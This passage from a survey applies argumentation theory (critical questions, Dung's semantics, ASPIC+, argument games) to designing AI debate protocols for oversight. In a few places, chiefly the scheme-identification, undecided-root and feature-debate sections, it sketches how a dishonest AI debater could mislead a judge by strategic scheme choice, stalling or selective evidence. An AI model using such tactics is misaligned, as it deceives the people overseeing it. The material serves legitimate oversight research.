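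The models failed at least one criterion in 18.2% of the scored defences, and the two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed 89.6% of the time. If both judges recorded failures at about that rate, they would agree about 70% of the time by chance, so kappa would be roughly 0.65. Models rarely contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument under questioning (2.1% of defences). More often they lost marks for hedging or narrowing a claim. Henselmans and colleagues note that their scoring cannot distinguish justified narrowing from unjustified narrowing. This matters for AI debate because an honest debater should sometimes concede a point. The dilemmas also had no agreed answers, so the results can't show whether critical questions help a judge reach the right one.

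### Identifying schemes

A typed rebuttal is only useful if the declared scheme is correct. In the same experiment, Henselmans and colleagues compared the reasoning each model produced before its verdict with the justification it gave afterwards. Depending on the model, the two used the same scheme in 58% to 80% of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but about 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models move towards schemes that are easier to defend in a few sentences. A debater under competitive pressure could do the same on purpose. But one judge model labelled all the schemes, so some of the mismatch may come from inconsistent labelling.

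Recognising a scheme is also different from judging whether someone has used it well. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) give the example of two arguments about the climate, one citing a climatologist and the other a talk-show host. Both appeal to an authority, but only the second is fallacious. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on online comments that either were free of fallacies or contained one of eight kinds. They then had a language model write two sound arguments on the topic of each fallacious comment, one using the comment's scheme and one using a different scheme.

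The classifier called 58.9% of the same-scheme arguments fallacious, compared with 16.6% of the sound comments in the original dataset. When an argument used a different scheme, the classifier labelled it with that scheme's matching fallacy 85.9% of the time. It had learned to recognise schemes without checking the answers to their critical questions, and three language models with no training on the dataset showed the same pattern. An AI judge with this weakness could count the label "expert opinion" against an argument that cites a good expert.

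Singh and colleagues also asked two people to sort 183 texts without fallacies into three groups: sound arguments that used one of the eight schemes, other arguments, and texts that were not arguments. The two people agreed on 86.3% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.74. Only three texts ended up in the first group, so that kappa mostly reflects how well people can tell arguments from other texts. They scored 0.50 on a measure of agreement about the first group alone.

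### Generating critical questions with language models

A model can also write critical questions directly from a text. For *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025), journalists and fact-checkers labelled nearly 5,000 questions about 220 contributions to debates on politics, morality and airline policy. A question is useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text, unhelpful if it is relevant but its answer is unlikely to do so, and invalid if it is off-topic, too general or based on a misreading. In the final trial of the labelling guidelines, two annotators agreed only moderately about which questions were useful (kappa of 0.54).

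*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used this collection. Thirteen teams submitted three questions for each of 34 texts, and each useful question earned a third of a point. A program matched each new question to the most similar one in the collection and copied its label. For each team's best entry, the organisers labelled the questions that had no close match, so the final score is the percentage of useful questions. The table gives the top four teams and the organisers' two baselines.

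| System | Final score | Score before manual labelling | Used schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante | 67.6 | 50.0 | For half of its candidates |
| COGNAC | 62.7 | 61.8 | Yes |
| StateCloud | 59.8 | 47.1 | No |
| DayDreamer | 58.8 | 55.9 | Yes |
| Baseline, Gemma 2 9B | 52.9 | 52.0 | No |
| Baseline, Qwen2.5 72B | 44.1 | 41.2 | No |

The winner produced 15 more useful questions than the better baseline, out of only 102 questions per entry. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, in which one model proposes questions and another selects the best. In the winning entry, GPT-4o did both jobs and chose three questions from eight.

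Schemes helped three of the top four teams, but two lower-ranked teams dropped them after finding too little benefit. The systems' mistakes would also matter in a debate. When Hillary Clinton mentioned a trade agreement without naming it, many systems made up the missing detail. Others generated questions that supported the speaker they were supposed to challenge. One team had two models debate whether each question was useful and a third decide. This did worse than using a single model because the debaters lost track of their positions.

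The systems used models from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably score higher. Judging the questions may be harder to improve. Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked three models to label questions without reference answers, and the models' agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1.

### Objections and replies

Theorists have never agreed on one list of schemes. The pragma-dialectical school recognises three basic schemes, based on signs, comparisons and causes, whereas Walton's catalogue has dozens. Godden and Walton reply that different lists can serve different purposes, so no single list has to be correct. This answer is less satisfying for a debate, because the choice of scheme determines which questions an opponent may ask. *R-Debater* (2025), which describes a system for generating debate speeches, allows several scheme labels for one utterance. A protocol could similarly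 let an opponent take questions from any scheme that fits. In the moral dilemmas, Henselmans and colleagues found similar scores across the common schemes, so a debater might gain little by choosing one over another.

Critics also worry that a list encourages people to ask questions by rote. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found that half the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, one of which asked what evidence a speaker had for a claim. In the shared task, teams that relied heavily on schemes tended to produce less varied questions. ELLIS Alicante avoided this by using schemes for only half of its candidate questions. A debate that allows one question per turn would also discourage routine questions, since a critic who asks one loses the chance to ask something better. But scoring systems can encourage routine answers. *TRACE* measures the share of applicable questions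 that have answers, and a debater could raise that share with perfunctory replies. Even good answers to every question don't prove an argument sound, because the questions cover only the typical ways an argument fails, as Godden and Walton acknowledge.

Some arguments fit no listed scheme. In a sample of 30 comments from one dataset, Singh and colleagues found 28 genuine arguments that used none of their eight schemes. Walton's full catalogue would cover more of them, and Henselmans and colleagues gave their judge about 45 additional schemes for such cases, though some may have no ready-made questions. Godden and Walton argue that critical questions merely apply three general tests to particular kinds of argument: whether the premises are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give enough support. An opponent can therefore use those tests even when no scheme fits. The defender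 in the patch dispute may find no scheme for "the edit only renames a variable", but the critic can still undermine that claim by pointing to a line of the edit that does something else.

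## Rules for deciding which arguments stand

The rule in the login dispute was that an argument stands unless another standing argument attacks it. This rule defines standing in terms of itself, which causes no trouble on a small tree but gives no clear answer when two arguments attack each other. Dung's 1995 paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, made the idea exact.

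Dung took his principle from a saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In his example, speakers from two countries at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first says his government can't negotiate with one that doesn't recognise it. The second answers that the first speaker's government doesn't recognise his either, and so far neither has won. The first then says the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange ends there, the first speaker wins.

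### Dung's definitions

An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks). AR is a set of arguments, and attacks is a set of ordered pairs in which (X, Y) means that X attacks Y. The patch dispute becomes:

```
AR      = {R, A, B, C, D, E}
attacks = {(A, R), (B, A), (C, R), (D, C), (E, D)}
```

The other definitions build on these two sets:

- A set S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
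- An argument X is acceptable with respect to S if S attacks every argument that attacks X. Later writers usually say that S defends X.
- A set S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

The set {R, B, D} contains everything the defender said. It is conflict-free, and it defends R because B attacks A and D attacks C. But E attacks D and nothing in the set attacks E, so the set fails to defend D and is not admissible. The set {C, E} is admissible because E attacks D, the only attacker of C. The empty set is always admissible because it has no members to defend.

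Caminada's *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* restates Dung's theory with three labels: in, out and undecided. An argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, so an argument with no attackers is in. An argument is out exactly when at least one of its attackers is in. Every other argument is undecided.

An extension is a set of arguments that a reasoner may accept together. Dung defined four kinds, and each kind matches a way of assigning labels under Caminada's two rules.

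| Extension | As a set of arguments | As a labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | An admissible set that contains every argument it defends | Any labelling that obeys the rules |
| Grounded | The smallest complete extension | As few arguments in as possible |
| Preferred | An admissible set that no larger admissible set contains | As many arguments in as possible |
| Stable | A conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it | No argument undecided |

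"As many as possible" means that no permitted labelling keeps all the same arguments in and adds others, so one preferred extension can be smaller than another. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable extension.

In the patch dispute, {B, E} is admissible but not complete, because it defends C but doesn't include it. Adding C gives {B, C, E}, which is the only complete extension.

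### Computing the grounded extension

Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, describe a procedure for finding the grounded labelling:

1. Label an argument in if it has no attackers, or if all its attackers are already out.
2. Label an argument out if an argument that is in attacks it.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes, then label everything left over undecided.

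In the patch dispute, E has no attackers, so E is in and D is out. D is C's only attacker, so C is in. On the other branch, B has no attackers, so B is in and A is out. The defender has defeated A but not C, so R is out and the critic wins.

Without E, nothing attacks D, so D is in and C is out. R is then in as well, because other arguments have defeated all its attackers. This is called reinstatement. Caminada notes that the principle has critics, but that many researchers consider it essential to defeasible reasoning.

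Dung described the same calculation with a function F, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, the smallest set for which F(S) = S. Starting from the empty set ∅, the patch dispute gives:

```
F(∅)         = {B, E}
F({B, E})    = {B, C, E}
F({B, C, E}) = {B, C, E}
```

R's status depends on whether any objection is left unanswered, not on how many arguments each side makes. If the critic raised ten objections and the defender answered only nine, R would be out. Answering all ten would put R in, even though nobody had given a positive reason to think the patch safe.

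### Why a tree of attacks has one winner

Dung called a framework well-founded if it has no infinite sequence of arguments in which each one attacks the one before it. He proved (Theorem 30) that a well-founded framework has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. An infinite sequence in a finite framework would have to repeat an argument, so a finite framework is well-founded if its attacks form no cycle. Every finite tree of attacks is well-founded because it has no cycles.

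To prove this with labels, suppose the grounded labelling leaves some argument X undecided. None of X's attackers is in, because X would then be out, and they are not all out, because X would then be in. So at least one attacker is undecided, and by the same reasoning it has an undecided attacker of its own. Repeating this step gives an endless chain of attackers, which contradicts the assumption that the framework is well-founded.

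The grounded labelling therefore marks every argument in or out, which makes the grounded extension stable. It is also the only complete extension, because any other would have to contain all of it plus at least one argument that it attacks.

A cautious reasoner using grounded semantics and a bold one using preferred semantics therefore agree about the patch. If each new argument in a debate can attack only earlier ones, the attacks can't form a cycle, so the designer of the protocol doesn't have to choose between the two semantics. This holds even if E attacks both D and B, which means the graph is no longer a tree.

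### Where the rules disagree

The rules can disagree only when attacks form a cycle. The standard example is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests he was not. The two arguments attack each other. Grounded semantics accepts neither, while preferred and stable semantics allow a reasoner to accept either.

An argument can also attack itself, as when someone argues that no testimony is reliable, on the grounds that a witness said so. No conflict-free set can contain this argument, so if it is the only argument in the framework, the grounded and preferred extensions are both empty. The framework then has no stable extension, because the empty set doesn't attack the argument outside it.

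A cycle of three arguments also has no stable extension. Suppose three witnesses each accuse the next of lying, so that a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. If a is in, then b is out, so c is in, and a must be out. Starting with a out leads to a similar contradiction, so all three are undecided. Dung compared this to a love triangle in which each person prefers the next, so that no pairing of the three is stable. He concluded that a framework without a stable extension isn't necessarily faulty, because the situation it describes may have no stable solution.

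The table shows these results, with the patch dispute for comparison.

| Framework | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch tree | {B, C, E} | {B, C, E} | {B, C, E} |
| Nixon diamond | Empty | {Quaker} or {Republican} | {Quaker} or {Republican} |
| Self-attacker | Empty | Empty | None |
| Cycle of three | Empty | Empty | None |

Some cycles lead to the same result under every rule. In Dung's example about negotiations, the first two arguments attack each other, but the accusation of terrorism has no attackers and defeats the second argument, so the first speaker wins.

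When there are several extensions, a reasoner needs a rule for turning them into a single verdict. A sceptical reasoner accepts an argument only if it belongs to every extension, and a credulous reasoner accepts it if it belongs to at least one. Caminada gives the example of Lars, who has a Norwegian mother and a Dutch father. One argument is that Lars is Norwegian and so likes ice-skating, and the other is that he is Dutch and so likes ice-skating. The arguments attack each other because Lars is assumed not to have both nationalities. Each preferred extension supports the conclusion that he likes ice-skating, so a sceptical reasoner accepts that conclusion under preferred semantics, but not under grounded semantics. Caminada doubts there is a good reason to exclude the labelling in which both arguments are undecided, as preferred semantics does, since a reasonable person could hold that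 position too.

The retrospective on Dung's paper gives an example closer to a real debate. The first argument supports vaccination programmes because they save lives, and the second opposes them because independent sources report serious side effects. In the third, medical organisations call those sources unreliable because they lack scientific evidence. In the fourth, the sources call the organisations unreliable because they have conflicts of interest. The first and second arguments attack each other, as do the third and fourth, and the third also attacks the second. The grounded extension is empty. The argument for vaccination is in two of the three preferred extensions, so even a sceptical reasoner using preferred semantics reaches no verdict.

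In an AI debate, a debater who expects to lose could try to leave the root claim undecided by starting a dispute between sources that neither side can settle. A zero-sum debate needs a winner, so the protocol would need a rule for who wins in that case. For example, the rule could place the burden of proof on whoever proposed the root claim.

### The last unanswered attack

On a tree, the rules all give the same result because under each of them the side that made the last unanswered attack wins. The critic won the patch dispute because the debate ended straight after E. If the defender had been able to reply that the patch changes only a comment in the imported file, E would be out and R would be in.

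The order of turns matters for the same reason. Suppose each turn adds one argument to the tree and every attack counts. A critic who speaks last can always defeat R by raising a new objection, however weak, but a defender who speaks last cannot save R if more than one objection to it still stands. A fixed limit on turns, as in the 2018 debate proposal, would favour the critic if this rule alone decided the verdict.

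The judge therefore has to decide whether each attack is sound, and a graph can reduce that work. In the patch dispute, rejecting either E's attack on D or C's attack on R would change the verdict. Rejecting any one of the other three attacks would leave R out, so a judge who is short of time should check the first two.

In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, Modgil explains when the result of a dialogue can be trusted to match Dung's theory. A move wins if every reply that attacks it loses, so the result can be worked out from the leaves up. Argument games that prove acceptance use a similar idea. The result matches Dung's theory only if the participants play "logically perfectly", meaning they make every argument that the rules allow and that follows from what they have publicly stated. Even then, the result doesn't account for what they know but haven't said.

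Caminada describes a labelling as a reasonable position that someone can defend without contradicting themselves, so acceptance in this sense does not imply truth. The retrospective also distinguishes acceptance from belief, since a person may accept a supreme court's decision without believing it is right. Baroni and colleagues add that Dung's rules cover only one step of a longer process. Someone must first construct the arguments and attacks, and afterwards work out which conclusions follow from the accepted arguments.

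Complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics also don't let anyone reject an argument merely because they doubt it. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (Müller, Vesic and Yun, 2026) gives the example of someone who argues that a violin is a Stradivarius because Alex says so. If nobody attacks the argument, every complete extension must include it. A listener might still suspect that Alex never said this, or knows nothing about violins, without having a counterargument to add to the graph. The same is true of a judge who finds E hard to believe after the defender has run out of turns.

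Müller and colleagues propose semantics in which a reasoner may reject an argument whose premises they doubt. A reasoner who accepts all the premises must normally accept the argument, unless they have information that undercuts it. The strict version requires this even if accepting the argument would create a conflict, whereas the weaker version lets the reasoner suspend judgement. For example, a newspaper reader may accept a report that Clara said Anne-Sophie owns the violin. If Diego says that Hilary owns it, the reader can accept that Clara made her statement and remain undecided about who owns the violin.

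In Modgil's dialogues, a participant can express doubt by asking why a claim is true. The question counts as an attack until the other side gives a reason. AI debate could let the judge do the same, so that an unsupported claim in the last turn would not win automatically.

### Preferences decide whether an attack succeeds

The patch tree also implicitly assumes that attacks go in only one direction. In full, C is the argument that the payment module is untested and the patch is therefore not safe to deploy. C and R contradict each other, so there is a case for drawing attacks in both directions. The same applies to A and R.

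With these extra attacks, the procedure still labels B and E "in" and A and D "out". But R and C now attack each other, and no accepted argument attacks either one, so grounded semantics leaves both undecided. There are two preferred extensions, {B, C, E} and {B, E, R}. The original tree gave the critic a clear win only because its attacks ran one way, from the later argument to the earlier one.

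In structured accounts of argumentation, whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the internal structure of the arguments. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes one such account, which builds arguments from premises and two kinds of rule. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion, while a defeasible rule only creates a presumption in its favour. Attacks can target only uncertain premises, defeasible steps and the conclusions of those steps, so anyone who rejects the conclusion of a strict rule has to challenge something it was derived from.

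ASPIC+ then compares the strength of the arguments at the point where they conflict. A rebuttal or an undermining attack fails if its target is strictly stronger, but an undercut succeeds regardless of strength. Suppose a jogger saw John in a London park one morning, but Jan says he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. Choosing between these arguments means deciding whether the jogger's eyesight is better evidence than Jan's word. We then learn that the police suspect John of a robbery in the park, and that Jan is his friend. This gives Jan a reason to lie, which undercuts the inference from his testimony without ranking the two sources.

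In the patch dispute with attacks in both directions, if a judge considers C stronger than R, R's attack on C fails and R is out again. If the judge considers R stronger, C's attack on R fails and R is in, even though nobody has answered E. If the judge considers neither stronger, both attacks succeed and grounded semantics gives no verdict.

Arguments built from several steps can be ranked in more than one way. Modgil and Prakken describe a library that may deny access to people who misbehave but must admit professors, and a professor who is snoring there. The argument for denying access has two steps, from snoring to misbehaving and from misbehaving to denial. The argument for admission has one. The rule about misbehaviour is stronger than the rule about professors, but the step from snoring to misbehaviour is weaker than both.

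The last-link principle compares only the final rules, so the library can refuse the professor. The weakest-link principle also compares the earlier steps and the premises, so the professor gets in. Modgil and Prakken report that some researchers favour the last-link principle for legal rules. They suggest that weakest link suits factual questions, because uncertainty at an early step should weaken whatever depends on it. Their example is someone who was born in Scotland, is therefore probably Scottish, and therefore probably likes whisky, but is also a fitness enthusiast, which suggests otherwise. Questions in AI debate are often factual, which would favour weakest link, but ASPIC+ leaves the choice to its users.

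Cancelling an attack can also let a reasoner accept two contradictory arguments, if the attack runs in only one direction and its target is stronger. To avoid this, *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) uses the original attacks to decide whether a set of arguments is conflict-free, and applies preferences only when deciding which arguments the set can defend. Some other systems reverse a failed attack, so that the stronger argument attacks the weaker one.

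### Why support links bring back disagreement

Bipolar frameworks add support links to Dung's framework, which has none. A common way to evaluate a bipolar framework is to turn the support links into extra attacks and then apply Dung's definitions. Prakken's *On Validating Theories of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* sets out four kinds of extra attack. In each row of the table, X comes to attack Y because of a third argument, Z. A support link in the table can also stand for a chain of support links.

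| Extra attack from X to Y | When it arises |
|---|---|
| Supported | X supports Z, and Z attacks Y |
| Secondary | X attacks Z, and Z supports Y |
| Extended | Z supports X, and Z attacks Y |
| Mediated | X attacks Z, and Y supports Z |

Which attacks to add depends on what support means. On the deductive reading, anyone who accepts the supporting argument must also accept the argument it supports, so supported and mediated attacks are needed. On the necessary reading, anyone who accepts the supported argument must also accept its supporter, so secondary and extended attacks are needed. *Argumentation frameworks with necessities and their relationship with logic programs* develops semantics for the necessary reading.

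The two readings can give opposite verdicts even on a tree. Suppose the critic raises only the objection about the login check, and the defender supports the reply with an engineer's review:

```
R: "the software patch is safe to deploy"
└── A attacks R: "it alters the login check"
    └── B attacks A: "the edit only renames a variable"
        └── S supports B: "a second engineer has reviewed the edit"
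            └── T attacks S: "she reviewed an earlier version"
```

T has no attackers, so T is in and S is out under both readings of support. If support is necessary, T also attacks B, because B depends on S. B is then out, A is in, and R is out. If support is deductive, B is unaffected when S is out, so B stays in, A is out, and R is in.

The two readings add different attacks, but neither creates a cycle here, so grounded, preferred and stable semantics still agree under each reading. The necessary reading is right if the review was the only reason to believe B, but wrong if the judge can confirm B by looking at the edit.

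Prakken examines whether structured accounts of argumentation favour any of these readings. He draws on Cohen and colleagues, who compared three combinations of extra attacks with four kinds of support in ASPIC+. They found only one full match, between necessary support and the relation of an argument to its own parts. Prakken concludes that the standard semantics for bipolar frameworks has not yet been shown to be a good theory of rational argument. This conclusion assumes that ASPIC+ is a good account.

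Brewka and Woltran (2010) allow more flexibility by giving each node its own acceptance condition. The condition for B could be that the review covered the current version, or that the edit shows only a change of name. Conditions can also represent linked premises, which must all hold, and convergent premises, any one of which is enough. But someone has to write a condition for every node, and two debaters would have reason to write different ones.

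A simpler solution is to treat support as part of an argument. The defender would include the review as a premise of B, and T would then attack B directly. If the defender can also point to the changed lines, that becomes a second argument against A and gets its own node. T doesn't attack the second argument, so A is out and R is in.

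## Argument games and dispute trees as proofs of acceptance

A program can label a graph and report which arguments are in, but someone who doubts the result will want to argue with it. In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada imagines a medical system that recommends a drug. A doctor who asks why would learn little from hearing that the argument for the drug belongs to the least fixed point of F. The doctor could instead object that the patient is diabetic and might suffer side effects, and the system could reply that recent studies found those effects to be minor. An argument game turns this kind of exchange into a proof. A proponent defends an argument against an opponent's attacks, under rules designed so that the proponent's success shows the argument is accepted under a particular semantics.

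A game is sound if the proponent's success guarantees that the argument is accepted under the semantics. It is complete if the proponent of an accepted argument can succeed however the opponent plays. Depending on the game, success means either winning once or having a winning strategy, which is a plan that beats everything the opponent could play.

### The Standard Grounded Game

Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor published one of the earliest of these games in 1997. The Standard Grounded Game has four rules:

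1. The proponent states the main argument.
2. The players then take turns, and each move must attack the argument the other player has just made.
3. The proponent may not repeat an argument, but the opponent may.
4. A player who has no move loses.

In the patch dispute, the defender is the proponent and starts with R, the claim that the patch is safe. Suppose the critic replies with A, that the patch alters the login check. The defender answers with B, that the edit only renames a variable. Nothing attacks B, so the defender wins. But if the critic replies to R with C, that the payment module is untested, the defender answers with D, the critic answers with E, and the defender loses. The defender can therefore win a game about R even though grounded semantics rejects R.

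An example from Caminada shows the problem more clearly. Argument Y attacks X, Z attacks both X and Y, and nothing attacks Z. The proponent states X, the opponent replies with Y, and the proponent answers with Z and wins. But Z also defeats X, so the opponent would have won at once by replying with Z instead of Y.

To prove that an argument is in the grounded extension, the proponent needs a winning strategy, which is a tree with the main argument at its root. Below each of the proponent's arguments are all the arguments that attack it, and below each of the opponent's arguments is one reply. Every path must end in a win for the proponent. If E didn't exist, the proponent would answer A with B and C with D, and the tree would have two branches. The strategy is part of the game tree, because it includes every move the opponent could make but only one move for the proponent at each turn.

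The ban on repetition stops the proponent from defending an argument with itself. In the Nixon diamond, the proponent puts forward the Quaker argument and the opponent replies with the Republican one. The proponent could only answer by repeating the Quaker argument, so the proponent loses. Someone defending the Republican argument would lose in the same way, so losing this game doesn't show that the other side is right.

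### What a person can accept and what everyone must accept

A complete labelling represents a reasonable position on a dispute. Caminada describes one game for determining whether an argument is accepted in at least one such position, and another for determining whether it is accepted in all of them.

The preferred game settles whether someone can accept an argument. Its players are M and S, named after Menexenus and Socrates. M says that an argument is in. S points out that an attacker of that argument must then be out, and asks why. M must answer with an argument that attacks the attacker. S may go back to any of M's earlier statements but may not repeat a question, while M may repeat an answer. S wins if M has no answer or if the same argument turns out to be both in and out, and M wins if S runs out of questions.

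M can defend the Quaker argument in three moves. M says it is in, S asks why the Republican argument is out, and M replies that the Quaker argument defeats it. M could defend the Republican argument the same way. But suppose M claims that Nixon had no settled view of war, a claim both arguments attack. S asks why the Quaker argument is out, and M answers that the Republican argument defeats it. S then points out that the Republican argument also attacks M's claim, so M has contradicted himself. Caminada compares this method to Socratic discussion and to cross-examination in court.

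The grounded discussion game settles whether everyone must accept an argument, which makes it a persuasion dialogue. It has four moves.

| Move | Player | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| HTB(X), "X has to be the case" | Proponent | Every reasonable position accepts X |
| CB(X), "X can be the case" | Opponent | Some reasonable position does not reject X |
| CONCEDE(X) | Opponent | The opponent now agrees that X has to be the case |
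| RETRACT(X) | Opponent | The opponent gives up the claim that X can be the case |

The opponent must retract an objection after conceding an argument that attacks it, and must concede an argument after retracting every objection to it. In the patch dispute without E, the defender claims that R has to be the case, the critic, as opponent, says that A can be the case, and the defender answers with B. Nothing attacks B, so the critic concedes B and retracts A. The same happens with C and D, and the critic then has to concede R. The game takes ten moves, two for each of the five arguments. If E is available, the critic uses it against D, and the defender has no reply.

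The proponent has the burden of proof, whereas the opponent only has to raise enough doubt. If either player's claim about an argument comes up a second time, the game ends and the proponent loses. M wins the exchange about Nixon in the preferred game, but the proponent loses it here because the Quaker argument appears twice.

In both games, one win is enough to prove acceptance. In the preferred game, M's answers and S's questions produce a labelling in which M has defended every argument M accepts. In the grounded game, the opponent can't concede an argument while any objection to it stands, so a careless opponent can't give away a win as in the example of X, Y and Z.

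Caminada explains in *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)* that losing the grounded game proves much less than winning it. Suppose the proponent could answer an objection with an argument that has no serious rival, but instead uses one side of a dispute like the Nixon diamond. The opponent replies with the other side. The proponent then has to repeat the first side and loses the game, even though the main argument is in the grounded extension.

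The proponent can avoid this mistake by numbering the arguments in the grounded labelling. An argument with no attackers gets 1. Any other argument that is in gets one more than the highest number among its attackers, and an argument that is out gets one more than the lowest number among its attackers that are in. In the patch dispute without E, B and D get 1, A and C get 2, and R gets 3. A proponent who always picks the available reply with the lowest number moves towards arguments that nothing attacks, and so never loops.

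### The benefit of recording what the players have settled

A winning strategy in the Standard Grounded Game can be far larger than the graph it comes from. Caminada gives an example with this structure:

```
M        the main argument
O1, O2   each attack M
R1, R2   R1 attacks O1, and R2 attacks O2
O3, O4   each attack both R1 and R2
Z        attacks both O3 and O4
```

The opponent can choose O1 or O2 and later O3 or O4, so the strategy tree has four branches, each ending in Z. Here n, the number of levels between M and Z, is 3. If O3 and O4 each get a reply, two new objections each attack both replies, and Z answers the new objections, then n rises to 5 and the number of branches doubles to eight. The table follows Caminada's formulas, which give 2 to the power (n + 1)/2 branches.

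| n | Arguments in the graph | Branches of the strategy | Nodes in the strategy | Moves in the grounded discussion game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 29 | 24 |
| 9 | 20 | 32 | 125 | 40 |
| 19 | 40 | 1,024 | 4,093 | 80 |

The grounded discussion game is slightly longer for the smallest graph but soon becomes much shorter as the graphs grow. Once the opponent has retracted O3 and O4 while arguing about R1, the opponent can't raise those arguments again against R2 and has to concede R2 immediately. If the proponent plays well, a game about an accepted argument needs only two moves for each argument it covers.

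Caminada and Podlaszewski, in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, used a similar record, called a commitment store, in an earlier game. In their example, one argument answers three different objections. Going through the answer each time takes 20 moves, but the commitment store makes four of them unnecessary because the opponent has already accepted the answer. In this earlier game, the proponent had to list the objections to their own claim and could sometimes win only if the opponent cooperated. The grounded discussion game removed both drawbacks.

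The order of the discussion matters too. In the grounded discussion game, an objection must address the latest claim that the opponent hasn't yet conceded. Caminada shows that without this rule, the proponent could lose with an acceptable argument. The proponent might give two replies that share a weakness, and have an answer to it. The opponent can attack the first reply on that ground, switch to the other before the proponent has finished answering, and make the same attack again. The repetition ends the game, and the proponent loses.

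Designers of AI debates could borrow both rules by keeping a list of settled claims and requiring debaters to finish one dispute before starting another. If the critic in the patch dispute has accepted that the edit only renames a variable, the defender shouldn't have to prove it again when the critic raises a different objection. The rules are harder to apply in ordinary language than in a graph, because someone has to decide whether a reworded objection is the same one. A debater trying to win also has no reason to concede, so the judge or the protocol would have to mark claims as settled.

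### Building arguments during the dispute

The games described so far begin with a complete list of arguments. In assumption-based argumentation, the players build their arguments from rules and assumptions as they go. Each assumption has a contrary, and a player can attack an argument only by proving the contrary of one of its assumptions. *A generalised framework for dispute derivations in assumption-based argumentation* (Toni, 2012) sets out a general procedure for such disputes.

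Her first worked example uses only letters, but it also fits a dispute about software. The proponent wants to prove that a patch is safe, using a rule that a patch is safe if its test results are reliable. The reliability of the results is an assumption, and the procedure records it as a defence. The opponent argues that the results are unreliable, assuming that the test server is out of date. The proponent picks that assumption as the "culprit" and argues that the server is up to date, assuming that its update log is accurate. The opponent finds no way to prove the log inaccurate, so the proponent wins with two defences (that the test results are reliable and that the log is accurate) and one culprit (that the server is out of date).

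A dispute tree underlies this exchange. It has the same shape as a winning strategy, with all attackers below each of the proponent's arguments and one reply below each of the opponent's. The tree is admissible if no argument appears on both sides, and grounded if it is finite. The Nixon diamond has an infinite tree in which the two arguments alternate. That tree is admissible but not grounded, which matches the results of the preferred and grounded games.

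Toni's procedure for admissible sets can work through an infinite tree in a finite number of steps because it skips assumptions it has already recorded. It records an assumption as a defence as soon as the proponent relies on it, even if the opponent is still attacking it, so an assumption can help to defend itself. The version for grounded semantics doesn't skip these assumptions, because it would then accept circular defences. A debate protocol that puts the burden of proof on the proponent should likewise skip only claims that the debaters have settled.

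The proponent can also fail by choosing the wrong assumption to attack. In another of Toni's examples, the opponent's argument depends on both of two assumptions. The proponent has no argument against one of them and gets stuck if it chooses that one, but it can successfully attack the other, whose contrary is a known fact. A program that gets stuck can go back and try the other assumption, which a debater with only one chance to speak can't do.

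In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, Fan and Toni (2014) have two agents build the whole framework together by stating rules, assumptions and contraries. Fan and Toni prove that if a dialogue succeeds, its claim is acceptable in the framework the agents have built. But the agents may make up rules or leave out things they know, so the result guarantees only that the claim survives the objections they raised.

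### When one line of AI debate is enough

AI debate as proposed in 2018 resembles the Standard Grounded Game, because the judge sees one line of argument rather than a tree. A win is good evidence only if the loser would have found a better reply had there been one, and the judge can't tell from the line alone whether the loser missed one. Switching to the Grounded Discussion Game wouldn't fully solve this problem, because its guarantee depends on a complete list of possible objections, which nobody has for a question in ordinary language.

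Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study debates in which both sides play as well as possible. In their model, the debaters know everything about the world. They choose answers at the same time and then argue in turn, and each wants the judge's final belief to be closer to their own answer than to the other's. A debate is "truth promoting" if the best strategies always produce the true answer.

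Most of their results concern a simple version called feature debate, in which each debater has N turns and reveals the true value of one feature of the world per turn. The judge updates correctly on the revealed values but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal.

If the answer depends on no more than N features, the debate reaches the correct result, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. With even one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a patch is safe only if it passes ten checks, and it passes them all. Each debater can report five results, and the judge initially gives each check an even chance of passing. The honest debater reports five passes, while the dishonest one talks about something irrelevant. The judge then concludes that the patch has a 1/2⁵, or about 3%, chance of being safe.

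Kovařík and Carey describe two other kinds of difficult question. The first kind, such as whether an odd number of checks passed, remains open until the last relevant feature appears. The second lets a dishonest debater stall by pointing to an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater then has to use a turn to explain the solution, and the dishonest one can raise another problem.

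Shorter debates can work if the features are independent pieces of evidence. Each piece then shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true) by a fixed amount, and the best strategy is to present the strongest evidence for one's own side. The judge's final log-odds are:

prior log-odds + strongest N pieces for − strongest N pieces against

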